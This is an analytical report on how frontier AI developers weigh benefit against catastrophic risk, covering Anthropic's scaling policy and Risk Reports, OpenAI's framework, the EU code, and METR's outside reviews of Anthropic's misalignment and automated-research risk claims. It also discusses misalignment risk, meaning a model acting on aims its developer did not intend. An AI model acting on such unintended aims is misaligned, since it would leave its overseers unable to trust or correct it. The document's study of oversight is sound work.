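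Quick trials are best at detecting large effects. If a new version improved learning by 0.05 standard deviations over the old one, a trial would need about 12,500 pupils for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if pupils were randomised individually. A company with millions of users could easily run a trial that size, but a school couldn't. Frequent testing also produces false successes. If a company ran 20 trials of a useless tutor, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result to advertise. Buyers would need to see all 20 results, so companies would have to register trials before starting them.

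Continuous trials may also run out of people willing to go without AI, as METR nearly did. Researchers can then still compare a new version with the old one, which is enough to decide whether to upgrade, but not whether a school should have an AI tutor at all. To study that, they would need some schools to agree to keep teaching without one, and the best time to ask is before all the other schools have bought one.

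## How release decisions for the most capable models treat benefit

Schools and hospitals can choose an AI system only after a developer has released the model behind it. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release the most capable, or frontier, models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a judgement that the benefits of its work justify the risks. OpenAI's published test is whether the risks are acceptable, and it does not include benefit. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk, but none of those reviews covers the benefits.

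### From acceptable risk to a balance

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, under a voluntary policy that it has revised many times since 2023. Before February 2026, it promised to reduce the absolute risk of its models, meaning all the risk left after safeguards, to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. However, the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

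The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made rivals' behaviour central. In the current version (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument has some force, because if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, withdrawing Claude would protect almost nobody. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all do, none will withdraw its model. Anthropic also publishes recommendations for keeping risk low across the whole industry, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

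Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each must contain a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether and why it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

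The procedure changes if Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. This rule applies when Anthropic judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe any benefits of carrying on, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and would presumably decide what counts as a major role.

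Judging each model against its rivals can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases from several companies each raise the chance of an attack by 5% over where the previous one left it, the chance rises by 63% overall, though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, where the baseline is a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

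In some situations, Anthropic promises to act on risk regardless of the benefits. If it clearly leads its rivals with a model that can automate AI research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay the model if necessary. If all its competitors with such models can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk. The benefits of going ahead therefore matter most when less careful competitors are close behind or ahead.

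### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has about 100 pages, about four of them on benefits. Anthropic rated three of its four catastrophic risks very low and the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, low but with substantial uncertainty. It concluded in a short paragraph that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because that work kept the company in a position to do good.

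Anthropic was judging itself as a company, not a product for a stated use. It argued that being among the leading developers lets it steer AI towards valuable uses such as medical research, make safety practices cheap enough for others to copy, and inform the public and policymakers. It tried to count only what it contributed beyond the rest of the industry. This comparison is sensible and demanding. If a biologist makes a discovery using Anthropic's model but would otherwise have used a rival's, Anthropic can't take credit for the whole discovery.

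Most of the evidence describes activities. Anthropic gave nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, published safety techniques that it says are now widely used, and supported a Californian law on frontier AI. More than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days. That figure shows the tools are popular, but not that the scientists did better research. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Other companies' use of Anthropic's safety techniques is better evidence, because Anthropic wanted them to adopt the techniques, but Anthropic didn't estimate how much this had reduced risk.

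Anthropic came closest to weighing a real trade-off when it discussed biology. It had filters to block requests that might help someone make a known weapon, and it considered extending them to cover new kinds. It worried that wider filters would hinder useful life sciences research, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. This is the right comparison because it weighs a particular precaution against a particular loss, but Anthropic didn't estimate how much the precaution would help or how large the loss would be.

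One way to reduce the conflict is to release a model in two forms, as Anthropic (2026) later did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Most people lose little from these blocks, but a virologist may lose a great deal. The benefit therefore depends on who can get a less restricted form and how quickly.

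The February argument also has a gap. Anthropic acknowledged that its success may speed up AI development everywhere, because rivals copy its models and investors see that AI makes money. It listed reasons this might increase risk, such as leaving less time for research and regulation, and reasons it might reduce risk, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic didn't decide which effect was larger. Yet every benefit it claimed depended on staying at the frontier, which also speeds up its rivals. If the acceleration does more harm than good, the verdict could be wrong even if everything else in the report is right.

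### A higher risk and the same verdict

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company still concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

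In February, Anthropic said that its account of benefits might have to carry more weight if risks rose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in an AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises what the company offered in August, including delaying the general release of a powerful model, refusing to let its AI be used for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting safety laws, and building robust safeguards. He thinks several of these have some merit but fall far short of what people hoped for from Anthropic.

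Some items could also be counted twice. Safeguards make Anthropic's models less dangerous, which already lowers the risk side of the comparison, so they are a separate benefit only if they also make other companies' models safer. Likewise, delaying a dangerous model is better than releasing it at once but no better than never building it. The delay counts as a benefit only if a less careful company would otherwise have built something similar, and Anthropic would need to argue for that.

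The August analysis of risk is much more detailed. The contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) show that it makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, followed by their limitations and a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also gave rough probabilities for new biological weapons: 1–10% that a given well-resourced group would try to make one, 1–10% that an attempt would succeed, and 5–20% per decade that somebody would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

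Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. With about ten such groups, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range that Mowshowitz says Anthropic cited. Mowshowitz considers several of the inputs too low.

Even if we accept the range, it is hard to say how much benefit is enough. Suppose an AI model raised the total risk by a tenth, and such a catastrophe would kill 20 million people. The model would cause an expected 100 deaths per decade at the low end of the range and 40,000 at the high end. Using it to save 1,000 lives per decade would clearly be worthwhile at the low end and clearly not at the high end. This uncertainty is a good reason not to expect a precise ratio like NICE's cost per QALY. But Anthropic could still say how large it thinks the benefits are, who gets them, and what finding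 would mean failing its own test. In February it did none of these, so it gave a verdict on its "societal cost-benefit test" without stating the standard of worth behind it.

### OpenAI and the EU code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It deals with severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. In biology, a tier 2 model can help a novice create a known threat, and a tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. If the risk left after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

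Benefit can't offset risk under this rule. A model expected to cure a disease would get no more leeway than one that writes advertisements. Like any simple limit on harm, the rule could block a system that prevents more harm than it causes, but it also means companies gain nothing from optimistic forecasts of benefit.

OpenAI has also made the rule somewhat cautious. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. To decide whether a model helps novices make weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' recent releases can't make a new model look harmless. However, the April 2025 version of its separate Preparedness Framework let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

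The main weakness of OpenAI's approach is that it describes its tiers in some detail but gives no figure for the chance of disaster it would consider "acceptable". Its staff make that judgement and write down their reasons, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts. The staff could let expected benefits influence the judgement without mentioning them. Anthropic makes its claim about benefits explicitly, so critics can at least dispute it.

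The EU's code, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its safety chapter is also about risk. Each developer sets criteria in advance for the risk it will accept, usually in tiers based on a model's abilities, and adds a safety margin. The developer should not go ahead if the risks fail those criteria. The European Commission supervises developers, but they choose the criteria and apply them first. They don't have to show that a model is useful, and usefulness doesn't excuse failing the criteria.

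The code therefore separates safety from worth more cleanly than drug regulation does, as the table shows.

| | Who judges safety | Who judges benefit | Can benefit offset risk? | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | The same people | Yes | The company's own account |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Nobody | Not openly | None required |
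| EU code of practice | The developer, under Commission supervision | Nobody | Not openly | None required |
| A new drug in England | The MHRA | The MHRA for clinical benefit, NICE for value | Yes, in the MHRA's decision | Usually randomised trials |

Drug companies answer to an outside body on both safety and benefit. The developer of a frontier model is the first to judge its safety, and either judges its benefit too or leaves that to customers, who have little reason to consider the danger to other people.

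### What outside reviewers have checked

Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers of a Risk Report whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewers also assess what Anthropic removed from the public version. None of these questions is directly about benefits, though a reviewer could dispute the benefits when answering the one about key claims.

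A full outside review is required only when the public report is heavily redacted and Anthropic concludes that a model can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report.

METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim, partly because of weaknesses in the reasoning.

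In October, METR's researchers reviewed the August claim that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

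That review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR, which had much wider access, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

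METR's findings show why a second opinion is useful even when it supports the first. A low risk that depends on limited abilities may not last, because the next model will probably be more capable. But Anthropic didn't need METR's approval to release anything, so METR's reviews are not safety certification. The October review appeared three months after the date covered by Anthropic's own assessment. All three reviews concern risk, so they don't test whether the scientists using Claude are discovering more or whether other developers have become safer.

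### Could an outsider judge the benefits?

When Anthropic judged itself favourably, Mowshowitz responded that the company obviously "cannot be objective about this". The problem would remain even if everyone at Anthropic were honest, because a developer doesn't bear all the harm it might cause. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. If the release would bring in $500 million of profit, the company gains on average, but society loses unless other people gain at least another $500 million.

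Commercial pressure has probably grown. In October, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had filed to go public. Investors will expect it to keep releasing competitive models.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic raised its own risk rating in August and disclosed several embarrassing mistakes. It also said it would keep Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use. This shows that Anthropic doesn't release every model it could, but not that it held Model 2 back because the risks outweighed the benefits. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic might not want to help its rivals catch up.

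Defenders of self-assessment can reply that an outside judge wouldn't know enough. Anthropic knows what its models can do, how people use them and what its competitors might copy. This is a serious difficulty in judging risk, but it can be overcome. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis. The FDA overcomes a similar disadvantage by refusing to approve a drug until its maker supplies the data.

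Giving a reviewer access to evidence doesn't give the public the same information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR says much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

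Insiders can miss important facts too. Mowshowitz describes how, for almost a year, Anthropic's biological filters failed to cover 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on its models. A company that can overlook such a long gap has a smaller information advantage than its defenders assume.

The reply is even weaker for benefits, because much of the best evidence is outside Anthropic. Anthropic can count the scientists who use Claude, but their laboratories know whether the work produced useful results. Rival developers know best whether they adopted one of Anthropic's safety techniques because Anthropic showed it was practical. An outside assessor could ask all of them without seeing any trade secrets.

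Some of the benefits Anthropic claims would be impossible for any assessor to verify. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if Anthropic had stayed behind its rivals, and inside information doesn't help much with that question. An assessor could still say which benefits had good evidence, which were plausible guesses, and which were safeguards that Anthropic had already counted when it rated the risk. METR might not be the right body for this, since its expertise is in what models can do and how they might cause harm. Economists and researchers who run trials would be better placed to judge the claims about science and education.

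Anthropic argues that the best way to apply its safety recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) also proposes that developers publish test results for four kinds of risk, as well as a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic has a stronger reason than OpenAI to want outside scrutiny of its benefits, because it relies on them to justify its risks. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could arrange this scrutiny without a change in the law, since Anthropic's policy already lets the Trust request an outside review of any section of a Risk Report.
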